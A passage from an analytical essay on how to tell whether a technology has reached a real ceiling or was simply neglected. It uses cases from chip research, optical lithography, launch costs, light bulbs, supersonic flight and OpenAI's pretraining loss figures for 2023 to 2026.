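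The 18-fold figure also depends on which spending counts. When Bloom and colleagues weighted every firm's budget by its share of semiconductor patents, the rise was 8-fold. A broader definition gave 26-fold. For Intel alone they found 347-fold, largely because Intel had just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Their January 2017 draft had put the industry's rise at 75-fold. Spending rose in every version, but an analyst can't determine from these data whether costs rose by 10% or 20% per doubling.

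Agricultural economists have made the main criticism of the method. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that it divides each year's growth by the same year's research, as if research took full effect at once and its results lasted forever. Farm research can take decades to have its full effect, and some of it only replaces knowledge that has stopped working, for instance when pests overcome a resistant crop variety. In the models Alston and Pardey prefer, constant research spending eventually produces no growth, because all of it goes into replacing lost knowledge. Growth per researcher can therefore fall without researchers becoming worse at their work.

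This objection is weaker for chips than for crops, because chipmakers don't lose transistors when research stops. A delay between research and results also affects the level of the estimated cost more than its trend. If effort grows by 7% a year and results take five years to arrive, using current effort overstates the cost by about 40% every year. Alston and Pardey accept that research effort has risen considerably relative to productivity growth. They dispute what that implies about researchers and ideas, but the cost test doesn't depend on the answer.

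*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the same interpretation with patent data, finding that firms now obtain more patents per unit of research. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* puts the increase for the average firm at 50% since 1977, though the ratio varies too much to be sure that it rose. Patents are a reasonable measure of inventions, but they don't measure the performance that computer buyers want. Research could yield plenty of inventions while each doubling still became more expensive.

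In two other cases in the working paper, the measured decline depends on which research is counted or which end date is used. For cotton, research productivity fell 3.8-fold from 1969 to 2009 if only work on better seed is included, but it rose if research on crop protection is included too. For new medicines, approvals per unit of research fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then recovered enough that the fall from 1970 to 2014 was only 5-fold. Anyone who had projected the 2007 trend forward would have expected a near halt just as productivity was improving.

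### Optical lithography and the forecasts of its end

Moore's law depended on lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. An aligner shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. Chipmakers judge aligners mainly by the smallest feature they can print, measured in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). From 1977 onwards, experts repeatedly forecast that optical aligners would soon reach their limit and give way to machines using X-rays or electron beams. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994; published as a journal article in 1995) investigated why the forecasts kept failing.

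The experts relied on a sound formula from optics:

$$\text{smallest feature} = k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here λ is the wavelength of the light and *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens. The factor *k*₁ depends on the resist, the optics and how well the chipmaker controls the process. The experts thought that wavelengths much below 240 nanometres were impractical, that *NA* could not go much above 0.167 and that *k*₁ was about 1. These values give a limit of 1.44 microns.

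They had a second formula to support the figure for the lens. A larger lens reduces the depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer within which the image stays sharp. This depth is 0.5λ/*NA*², and chipmakers around 1980 wanted it to be three times the size of the smallest feature. With *k*₁ at 1, the condition becomes

$$\frac{0.5\,\lambda}{NA^2} = \frac{3\,\lambda}{NA}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad NA = \frac{0.5}{3} \approx 0.167$$

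The next table shows the results of the first formula for successive values. The last row describes the best machines of the 2010s that still used ordinary lenses.

| Case | Wavelength (nm) | *NA* | *k*₁ | Smallest feature (microns) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligners of the late 1970s | 436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Limit forecast at that time | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| With the larger lenses of about 1990 | 240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
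| With the best laboratory processes as well | 240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Machines of the 2010s | 193 | 1.35 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

Henderson traces the error about the lens to three assumptions. The experts assumed that aligners would keep focusing light with mirrors, which were hard to enlarge, but machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978. They thought lens-making was a mature craft, but the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon then entered the industry and made a series of breakthroughs. And they treated the threefold depth of focus as fixed, although chipmakers later learned to manage with a depth about equal to the feature size. Better resists and process control also lowered *k*₁. Most of the numbers in the formula therefore reflected the engineering of 1977, although the formula itself was correct.

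By the early 1990s, experts had moved the predicted limit to about 0.2 microns and expected optical lithography to lose its lead within three or four years. They were wrong again. In 2002 Hogan reported in the trade magazine *Photonics Spectra* that optical tools routinely printed lines narrower than 0.2 microns. According to the abstract of a 2026 talk by Goossens, *k*₁ is now below 0.30 for the most demanding layers made with deep ultraviolet light. Chipmakers did not begin moving those layers to extreme ultraviolet, a much shorter wavelength, until 2019. According to SemiWiki, an industry website, X-ray lithography failed mostly because of the false belief that optical methods would stop at 0.25 microns.

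Costs were misleading in the same way as the physics. Henderson plotted the smallest feature against cumulative R&D effort in person-years, and the curve flattened as the textbooks predict. The price of an aligner rose from a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s to between two and three million by the early 1990s. Someone applying the cost test then could easily have concluded that a ceiling was close, but features went on to shrink by another factor of five or more. Steeply rising costs are therefore much better evidence of a ceiling when the limiting quantities are constants of nature than when they are lens sizes and customers' habits.

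The forecasts also influenced where the money went. IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. Henderson notes that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, historians could have explained the change as the inevitable exhaustion of optical wavelengths, and nobody would have learned how much further optical lithography could go.

### Costs that outsiders can't see

Henderson could plot effort because she had assembled the R&D costs of every aligner development project from 1962 to 1986, using company records and interviews with more than a hundred people. Few analysts have that kind of access, because companies keep the cost of a particular improvement secret, whether the improvement is a new lens or an AI training run. Analysts often use prices instead, but prices include profit and fall when competition increases, even if the next improvement has become harder.

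Producers may also redirect effort before the cost curve shows whether there is a ceiling. If the producers of the saturating technology in the first table had stopped after 3 points, an analyst would have seen multiples of 1.5 and 1.7, compared with 2 for the logarithmic technology, so the saturating one would have looked like the better prospect despite its ceiling.

Delays make the last observations even less reliable. Suppose 100 engineers add 10 points a year, and their work takes two years to reach the product. Managers then cut the team to 20. For two years the product still gains 10 points a year from earlier work, so the apparent effort per point falls from 10 engineer-years to 2. Gains then drop to 2 points a year, and the apparent effort returns to 10 engineer-years per point. The true effort per point never changed. An analyst can avoid this mistake only by matching each gain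 to the work that produced it.

### Ceilings fitted to unfinished curves

When cost data are missing, it is tempting to fit an S-curve to performance over time and let the software estimate the ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this usually fails until the curve has bent. The most common S-curve, the logistic, follows the equation

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)$$

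where *y* is performance, *k* is the initial growth rate and *L* is the ceiling. While *y* is small compared with *L*, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential, whatever the ceiling. The table compares two such curves that start at 1 and have the same *k*, 0.5 a year.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
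| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 16.9 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 35.5 | 51.8 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 129.3 |

After four years the curves differ by only 5%, though one ceiling is ten times the other. Measurement error or a slightly different estimate of *k* could hide that difference. Sandberg and colleagues also describe S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, no one could work out the ceiling of such a curve, even from unlimited data without any error.

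Early fits tend to put the bend close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Forecasts of peak oil have followed this pattern. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have kept predicting an imminent peak since then while production rose. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows sharply at first. Knowing how the process works also improves the estimate. In their simulations, the true ceiling was 1.00 and the software fitted five noisy points from before the bend. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These results make the method look more accurate than it is, because the software could consider only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on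 the right answer.

Curve-fitting software may not warn that an estimated ceiling is unreliable. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) presents a more elaborate way of fitting saturation curves, and reports that the method returns a plateau with a narrow margin of error even if the data end while the curve is still rising. One check is to repeat the fit without the most recent data, then add those data back in stages. If the estimated ceiling rises with each addition, the estimate mostly reflects where the data stop.

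METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in half its attempts. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The fitted curve rises fastest on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve rises fastest at half its ceiling, so progress would level off at about twice that date's level. The curve fitted the past data better than METR's exponential did, but Ge and colleagues stressed that the data alone could not rule out either curve and that they were not making a forecast.

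The curve soon failed to predict later progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported that the longest measured time horizon had risen from about 5 hours to about 12 with a model released two and a half months after the previous leader. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. By November METR had added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described progress as rapid and increasingly hard to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that require judgment.

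Ge and colleagues also fitted a model with separate curves for base models and for reasoning, the skill that developers add in later training. They placed the bend for base models at 21 November 2024 and suggest that the cost of scaling had become prohibitive. But their model uses release dates and test results, with no figures for spending or computing power, so even if the date is right, it can't show whether the next improvement had become too expensive or the companies had found a better use for their money.

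## Whether effort returned when incentives changed, and what it achieved

American fuel economy started rising again soon after the standards rose. The third test is whether the same sequence occurred elsewhere. It requires separate evidence on whether effort returned to the headline metric once improving it became worthwhile, and on whether the metric then improved.

When effort returns after incentives change, a lack of gains points to a ceiling, and quick gains point to earlier neglect. If effort never returned, a flat metric is not evidence for either explanation. A new law or government programme counts as returned effort only if it gives the people doing the work a reason to improve the metric, which is easy to overlook.

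### The cost of reaching orbit

Engineers usually compare rockets by the cost of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit, between about 160 and 2,000 kilometres up. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) lists this cost for three dozen rockets. The table gives some of these costs in 2018 dollars.

| Rocket | First flew | Cost per kilogram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vanguard | 1950s | $894,700 |
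| Saturn V | 1960s | $5,200 |
| Proton (Soviet) | 1960s | $4,100 |
| Space shuttle | 1980s | $61,700 |
| Delta II | 1980s | $15,300 |
| Ariane 5G | 1990s | $13,100 |
| Falcon 9 | 2010s | $2,700 |
| Falcon Heavy | 2010s | $1,400 |

For the 22 rockets that first flew between 1970 and 2000, Jones gives an average of $18,500. The figures in his appendix have a simple mean of $18,600 and a median of about $16,000. The median is lower because the shuttle and the small Pegasus rocket raise the mean. The seven cheapest rockets, at roughly $10,000 or less, were all Soviet or Chinese designs, and governments may have subsidised them.

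The $18,500 figure clearly did not reflect a performance ceiling, since the Saturn V had already launched cargo for less than a third of that. The best Western result then got worse, as happened with gasoline cars after 1990.

NASA had tried to make launches cheaper in the meantime. It designed the space shuttle for frequent, routine flights, with a reusable orbiter and boosters. But each orbiter needed months of inspection and repair between missions, and Jones cites an estimate that launch operations required 10,000 contractors and 1,000 civil servants. An analyst applying the third test in 1990 would have seen a decade of well-funded work and a cost several times higher than before, and could reasonably have diagnosed a ceiling.

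That diagnosis would have been wrong because the contractors still had little reason to cut costs. NASA mostly used cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a company's costs and add a fee. Suppose a rocket costs $100 million to build and the fee is $8 million. A contractor that finds a way to build it for $60 million still earns $8 million, and may earn less next time if officials base the fee on expected costs. At a fixed price of $108 million, the same saving would raise the contractor's profit from $8 million to $48 million.

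In 2006 NASA changed how it paid for new cargo vehicles. It set aside a fixed $500 million, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that companies received this money in fixed-price payments for reaching performance milestones. Gaetani and Whalley (2026), in *Old Space, New Space*, note that the companies also kept more control over design and carried more of the risk. SpaceX, one of these companies, built the Falcon 9 with nine identical engines and made most of the parts itself. Developing the rocket under traditional contracts would have cost $1,383 million, according to NASA's cost model, compared with an estimated $443 million for SpaceX.

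Fixed prices alone were not enough. Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026) report in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* that the US government bought launches from Boeing and Lockheed Martin at fixed prices from 2002 to 2005, while paying separately for development and infrastructure. The two companies then combined their rocket businesses in the United Launch Alliance (ULA), which was the only supplier of the government launches in the study from 2007 to 2016. When SpaceX qualified to compete for military launches, it won its first contract by bidding 40% below ULA. ULA responded by cutting the prices of its existing rockets by up to a third. The rockets had not changed, so technology had not been keeping those prices up, although some of the cut may have come out of profit. In the economists' model, SpaceX's entry doubles the probability that ULA will want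 to develop a cheaper rocket, and ULA did develop one.

Before SpaceX, government buyers had reason to care more about reliability than price. Su and colleagues cite an Air Force official who put the cost of an earlier GPS satellite at about $500 million and a Falcon 9 launch at around $65 million. An extra 2% chance of losing that satellite costs $10 million on average, so a buyer would need a large discount to accept a slightly riskier rocket. Inventors had also found more valuable work. Gaetani and Whalley found that space patents grew fastest in the 1990s, mostly in satellites, software and communications rather than rockets.

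The fall to $2,700 a kilogram was less sudden than it looks. Jones calculated that figure by dividing SpaceX's 2018 list price of $62 million by the rocket's maximum payload of 22,800 kilograms. The first version, in 2010, carried only about 10 tonnes for roughly $50 million, or about $5,000 a kilogram, which is close to the Saturn V. The renewed effort therefore roughly matched the old record before beating it. Customers also paid more than the list price implies. The Air Force awarded SpaceX a launch for $96.5 million in 2017, and delivering cargo to the International Space Station became only about four times cheaper than on the shuttle, because it needs a separate capsule.

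Reusable boosters explain little of this first fall in launch costs. Jones wrote in 2018 that reuse had not yet reduced costs, so the earlier savings came from simpler design, cheaper manufacturing and better management. Later reductions owe more to reuse, so they are weaker evidence of earlier neglect.

Alessio Terzi and Francesco Nicoli date the end of the plateau earlier. In research described in the University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*, they found that costs stalled in the early 1970s and began falling again in the early 1990s. The average reached $3,868 a kilogram in 2025. Each doubling of the total cargo ever launched reduced costs by about 17% before 1989 and 44% afterwards. The comparison favours the later period somewhat, because it takes much less cargo to double a small total than a large one. They used data on more than 4,400 launches,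 while Jones's average counts each rocket design once, however often it flew. Cheap Soviet rockets became available to Western customers after the Cold War, which could have lowered the average price without any improvement in rockets.

Despite these uncertainties, launch cost is a strong case of neglect. Engineering effort returned when there was a real incentive to save money, and costs fell well below the old plateau within about a decade.

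### The incandescent lamp after 2007

An ordinary 100-watt bulb produces about 17 lumens (units of light) per watt, and that figure had barely changed for decades when the US Congress passed an efficiency law in 2007. From 2012, the law required replacements for the 100-watt bulb to use at most 72 watts, produce at least 1,490 lumens and last at least 1,000 hours. Similar limits for dimmer bulbs took effect by 2014.

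An incandescent bulb heats a tungsten filament to about 2,800 K, where most of its radiation is infrared. A hotter filament gives off a larger share of visible light, but tungsten melts at 3,695 K. A filament at that temperature would produce about 52 lumens per watt, which is the ceiling for a bare filament.

In practice, the filament wears out long before it gets that hot, because tungsten evaporates faster as it heats up. Lighting engineers use approximate rules for what happens when the voltage *V* changes slightly:

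$$\text{light} \propto V^{3.4}, \qquad \text{power} \propto V^{1.6}, \qquad \text{lifetime} \propto V^{-13}$$

Lumens per watt therefore rise with about *V*^1.8. The 72-watt limit required 1,490/72, or 20.7 lumens per watt, which is 22% more than the old bulb. Reaching it by voltage alone would take 11.7% more voltage and reduce a 1,000-hour lifetime to

$$1{,}000 \times 1.117^{-13} \approx 240\ \text{hours}$$

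Sources put the exponent for lifetime at about 12 to 16, but any value in that range leaves the bulb far short of the required 1,000 hours.

Manufacturers met the limit with halogen bulbs. The halogen gas returns evaporated tungsten to the filament, which can then run hotter without wearing out sooner. Some bulbs also had a coating that reflected infrared radiation back onto the filament, so it needed less electricity to stay hot.

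| Source of light | Lumens per watt |
| --- | --- |
| Old 100-watt bulb | 17 |
| 72-watt halogen replacement | 21 |
| 70-watt halogen with reflective coating | 23 |
| Bare tungsten at its melting point | 52 |
| Philips LED bulb of 2012 | 94 |

The coating helped only a little because some infrared passes through it, some reflected rays miss the thin filament, and the gas and wires carry heat away. The ideas were also old. General Electric had developed halogen lamps by 1959, so the law mainly brought a more expensive method into ordinary household bulbs.

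Some effort returned briefly to incandescent lamps. In February 2007 General Electric announced an incandescent bulb that would start at about 30 lumens per watt and eventually reach about 60. It stopped the project in 2008 to concentrate on LEDs, which produce light in a semiconductor without a hot filament. The Philips LED bulb in the table cost about $50 at first, but within several years competing bulbs sold for a few dollars. In 2022 the US government set a minimum of 45 lumens per watt, which ordinary halogen bulbs could not meet.

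The small gains are therefore consistent with a limit set by cost, below the physical ceiling for bare filaments. Better reflectors might have raised efficiency further. In 2016 Ognjen Ilic and colleagues at MIT reported a laboratory lamp with reflecting layers around its filament that reached about 45 lumens per watt, and they calculated that much higher values were possible. But LEDs were already cheaper and better, so manufacturers had little reason to find out how efficient a filament bulb could be.

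### Civil supersonic flight after the 2025 order

The incentive to develop civil supersonic flight has only begun to change. Military speed records had long shown that speed was not the obstacle. Since 1973, the US has banned civil supersonic flights over land, except by special permission, to protect people from sonic booms. In an executive order of 6 June 2025, the president directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to repeal the ban.

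FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the proposed replacement, would limit noise instead of speed. The pressure jump from a boom could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground, about one-eighteenth of what Concorde typically produced.

An aircraft can stay within that limit by a method called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air, so its speed is about 660 miles per hour at cruising altitude and 760 near the ground on a mild day. As a boom descends into warmer air, it bends upwards. If the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at the ground, the boom turns back before it reaches the ground. In these conditions the aircraft can fly at up to about 760/660, or Mach 1.15, without its boom reaching the ground, although wind and temperature change the figure. That is 35% faster than a Boeing 787 but much slower than Concorde, so this method would not bring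 Concorde's speed back to overland routes even if the repeal succeeded.

Boom Supersonic, an American company, flew its small XB-1 test aircraft past Mach 1 in January 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) calls it the first independently developed jet to break the sound barrier and credits it with achieving Mach cutoff. NASA is testing another approach with the X-59, whose long nose and unusual shape keep shock waves from merging into a loud boom. Hatfield (2026), in *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*, reports that it reached about Mach 1.1 on 5 June 2026. It reached its target speed and altitude a week later, according to Cameron (2026) in *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*. NASA had planned for Mach 1.4 at about 55,000 feet. It intends to fly the X-59 over several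 communities to learn how people react to the quieter sound.

Neither aircraft shows that the order brought effort back. The XB-1 broke the sound barrier four months before the order, and NASA had hired Lockheed Martin to build the X-59 in 2018. Investors may have expected the rules to change, but NASA was doing the research that regulators needed to change them. An analyst who counted only flights after June 2025 would credit the order with work already under way.

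Aero Corner's *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric*, written after the comment period closed on 17 August 2026, reports that the FAA had still not issued a final rule. It describes a dispute over whether to limit the pressure of a sonic boom or how loud it sounds to people. Boom has designed its planned airliner, Overture, around Mach cutoff. If the FAA adopts the pressure limit and later changes to a loudness standard, manufacturers may have to meet a different target.

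Supersonic aircraft also need separate rules for take-off and landing noise. The FAA planned to propose them later in 2026 and has a June 2027 deadline for final noise standards. It does not expect manufacturers to apply for certification of supersonic aircraft before then, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026). Congress was considering its own bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. A law would probably give investors more confidence than a rule, because a later administration can reverse a rule more easily.

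Cost may still stop supersonic airliners after the rules change. The ban never covered flights over the open ocean, yet no airline has offered a supersonic service across the Atlantic since Concorde retired. Supporters of repeal can reply that the ban made the market too small to pay for developing a better aircraft. If a new aircraft eventually makes money mainly over land, the ban was probably a major cause of the plateau, but if it makes money only over the oceans, cheaper technology is a better explanation. Airliners take about a decade to develop, so the absence of a supersonic service in 2030 would be little evidence for or against either explanation.

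### The sailing ship effect

The arrival of a rival technology also changes incentives. According to a popular claim, firms that make the old technology respond by improving it faster than before. This is called the sailing ship effect, after the supposed burst of improvement in sailing ships when steamships began to compete with them. If the claim is true, the performance of many technologies levels off well before it reaches its limit, and competition from a rival can show how much improvement was still possible.

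Writers who made the claim include Richard Foster, who proposed the S-curve, and the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two cases that others had treated as model examples of the effect and found it in neither. Quantitative evidence from maritime history also shows no such burst in sailing ships themselves.

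Howells's result weakens the third test in both directions. A late improvement in an old technology doesn't necessarily mean that a threat made firms work harder on it. And if firms often don't respond to a threat by working harder on the old technology, one that fails to improve may have received no extra effort. General Electric, for instance, responded to the threat from LEDs by making them itself.

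Carburettors, which mix fuel and air for an engine, appeared to improve quickly in the 1980s, when electronic fuel injection was replacing them. Daniel Snow, a management scholar, considered two explanations besides harder work by their makers. Carburettors may have disappeared first from the cars where they performed worst, and makers may have added parts from the new technology to them.

The first explanation is a change in which cars or ships are counted. Suppose half of all cars with carburettors get 30 miles per gallon and the other half get 20, for an average of 25. If fuel injection replaces the carburettors in all the 20-mpg cars, the average for the remaining carburettor cars rises to 30, a 20% gain even though no carburettor has improved. Similarly, sailing ships kept some long bulk-cargo routes after steamships had taken much of the other trade. An analyst can check for this by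 following the same kind of car or the same route over time.

Gains from borrowed parts are harder to separate out. Many late carburettors used an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and an electronic controller to adjust the fuel mixture, much as fuel injection systems did. Some late sailing ships carried small steam engines to haul on ropes and raise anchors. Such parts improved the old technology, but the gains were not available before the rival existed, so they are poor evidence of earlier neglect. Comparing versions with and without the borrowed part gives a better estimate of what the old technology could have achieved alone.

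A new invention can also remove a real ceiling without competition from a rival, so an analyst should check when each important component became available. Most of the Falcon 9's early savings came from identical engines and in-house manufacturing, which would have been possible decades earlier. It is less clear that routine booster landings would have been, because they depended partly on better guidance and computing.

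One incentive can also be mistaken for another. *The legend about sailing ship effects* describes carmakers improving conventional engines while moving only slowly to electric drives, and interprets this as a sailing ship effect. But the carmakers also faced stricter limits on carbon emissions, which would have given them a reason to improve those engines even if nobody had been building electric cars.

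## AI pretraining from 2023 to 2026: what flattened and how it is measured

In November 2024 The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that the next large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were improving less than the companies had hoped. The reports mattered because the companies had based their plans on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, training text and computing power.

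### The reports of November 2024

The most detailed story was about an OpenAI model code-named Orion. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a newsletter article that summarised the reports, cited anonymous employees who said that Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training. But the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google employees were disappointed with the next version of Gemini, and Anthropic's schedule for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped. One suspected cause was a shortage of good, unused text. OpenAI had tried training Orion on text written by AI models, but this made it too similar to its predecessors.

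Leading figures disagreed about what this meant. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "There is no wall." Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no evidence of levelling off, but added that progress could stop at any time. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, called the 2010s the age of scaling and said that scaling the right thing now mattered more. In Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall*, Sophie Lebrecht of the Allen Institute for AI said that performance was saturated in pretraining but had plenty of room to improve in post-training. In the same article, a Gartner analyst said that no chief information officer had ever asked him for a model with 10 trillion parameters instead of 8 trillion, which suggests that demand was already satisfied. By January 2025 the idea had reached the policy literature. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the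 Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that pretraining scale drives progress, just as growing evidence suggested that pretraining might be hitting a wall.

Few of these people said which quantity had flattened. The employees talked about performance in general, while the scaling laws describe loss. Other commentators were referring to test scores, or to their impression that new models were no longer a big step forward.

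### Compute, task scores and loss

Training compute for the industry's largest models kept growing. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and several 2025 models at ten or more times that. Some of these estimates include RL, and they don't show how much pretraining compute OpenAI used for each of its own models.

Scores on tasks also kept rising. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, according to the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and it began when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The fourth was based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a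 model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

Only pretraining loss flattened, and the evidence for that comes from OpenAI. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best models gain about 16.6 ECI points a year, so the 22-point difference is about 16 months of progress. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

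The same thing happens on a smaller scale in models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted the equation

$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date}$$

The coefficient *c*, the yearly gain among models whose base models have the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of that pace was possible without any reduction in loss. Rising task scores in 2025 are therefore not evidence that pretraining was improving.

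### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them on the same set of internal code, which it had kept out of training. The table gives the main values. Its last column is *e* to the power of minus the loss, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Released | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
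| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 | about 2.5 | about 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 | about 2.4 | about 42% |
| Best models of late 2026 | 2026 | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | 45% or more |

Mowshowitz points out how little the loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, and by GPT-6.2 it had fallen by more than 0.1.

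These seemingly tiny differences add up over a long text. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 the loss fell by 0.034 per token. Over a file of 1,000 tokens the total loss falls by 34, so GPT-4.5 assigns the whole file a probability *e*³⁴, or nearly 600 trillion, times higher than GPT-4 does. The same file compressed with GPT-4.5 takes up 3.7% less space than with GPT-4. Neither number measures how much more useful the model is. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but they have to learn from experience which abilities come with which loss.

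### The two-slope fit

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR with Tom Cunningham, plotted OpenAI's losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

$$L(t) = \begin{cases} L_0 - 0.022\,(t - t_0) & \text{before the break} \\ L_0 - 0.156\,(t - t_0) & \text{after the break} \end{cases}$$

Here *t* is the date in years, *t*₀ is the date of the break and *L*₀ is the loss on that date. The usual method is to try many break dates, find the best pair of lines for each, and keep the date with the smallest total squared error. The fitted break is in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also put on its chart, probably because that model has no release date.

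The factor of seven is not very reliable. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and the break, but it had already fallen by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The first line averages this early drop with the long standstill that followed, and describes neither well. If the analysis had started with GPT-4, the first slope would have been close to zero and the ratio far higher than seven. The second slope depends on a few models released within about nine months. It is safer to say that the loss fell, stayed almost level for nearly three years except for one model, and then fell by more than 0.1 within a year.

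### What GPT-4.5 says about a ceiling

The exception is GPT-4.5, the released version of Orion, which was the main subject of the 2024 reports. Its loss was lower than GPT-4's, so pretraining had not reached a ceiling at 0.91. The employees' disappointment is still understandable, because the improvement over GPT-4 was less than half as large as GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5.

OpenAI's later models had higher losses than GPT-4.5, including GPT-5.2, which came out ten months after it. A performance ceiling can't explain this, because OpenAI already had a base model with a lower loss and chose to build its main products on others.

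A cost limit could explain it, though. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, and OpenAI first charged developers $75 per million input tokens for it, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4 and $5 for GPT-4o at launch. A gap that wide suggests that GPT-4.5 was expensive to run, although price is only indirect evidence of cost. OpenAI had also found another use for its computing power, which was training reasoning models. Pachocki recalled in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that an internal project had made him confident in mid-2023 that the company could scale up this training.

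Losses on this set of code fell below 0.8 in 2026, so any floor for it is below 0.8. The floor for other kinds of text will be different.

### A small sample of code

All of this assumes that OpenAI's series measures what it appears to measure. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI acknowledges the held-out set is small. Suppose the penalty per token has a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the average over *n* independent tokens is then 2/√*n*, which is 0.02 for 10,000 tokens and 0.002 for a million. With 10,000 tokens, GPT-4.5's lead of 0.034 over GPT-4 would be doubtful, but the fall of more than 0.1 in 2026 would not be.

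The error in comparing two models should be smaller than this, because both are tested on the same text and a difficult passage raises the loss of both. But tokens from the same file resemble one another, so a million tokens contain less information than a million independent ones.

A bigger concern is that the sample may not be representative. A private codebase is useful because models are unlikely to have memorised it from the web, but it reflects one company's habits and tools. If the code is recent, it may use software libraries that did not exist when OpenAI collected GPT-4's training text, and GPT-4 would do worse on it for that reason alone.

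### The change of tokenizer

OpenAI's older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used the cl100k tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. With GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI switched to o200k, which has about 200,000. A larger vocabulary contains more long words and common phrases, so the same text usually becomes fewer, longer tokens. This raises the loss per token. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this.

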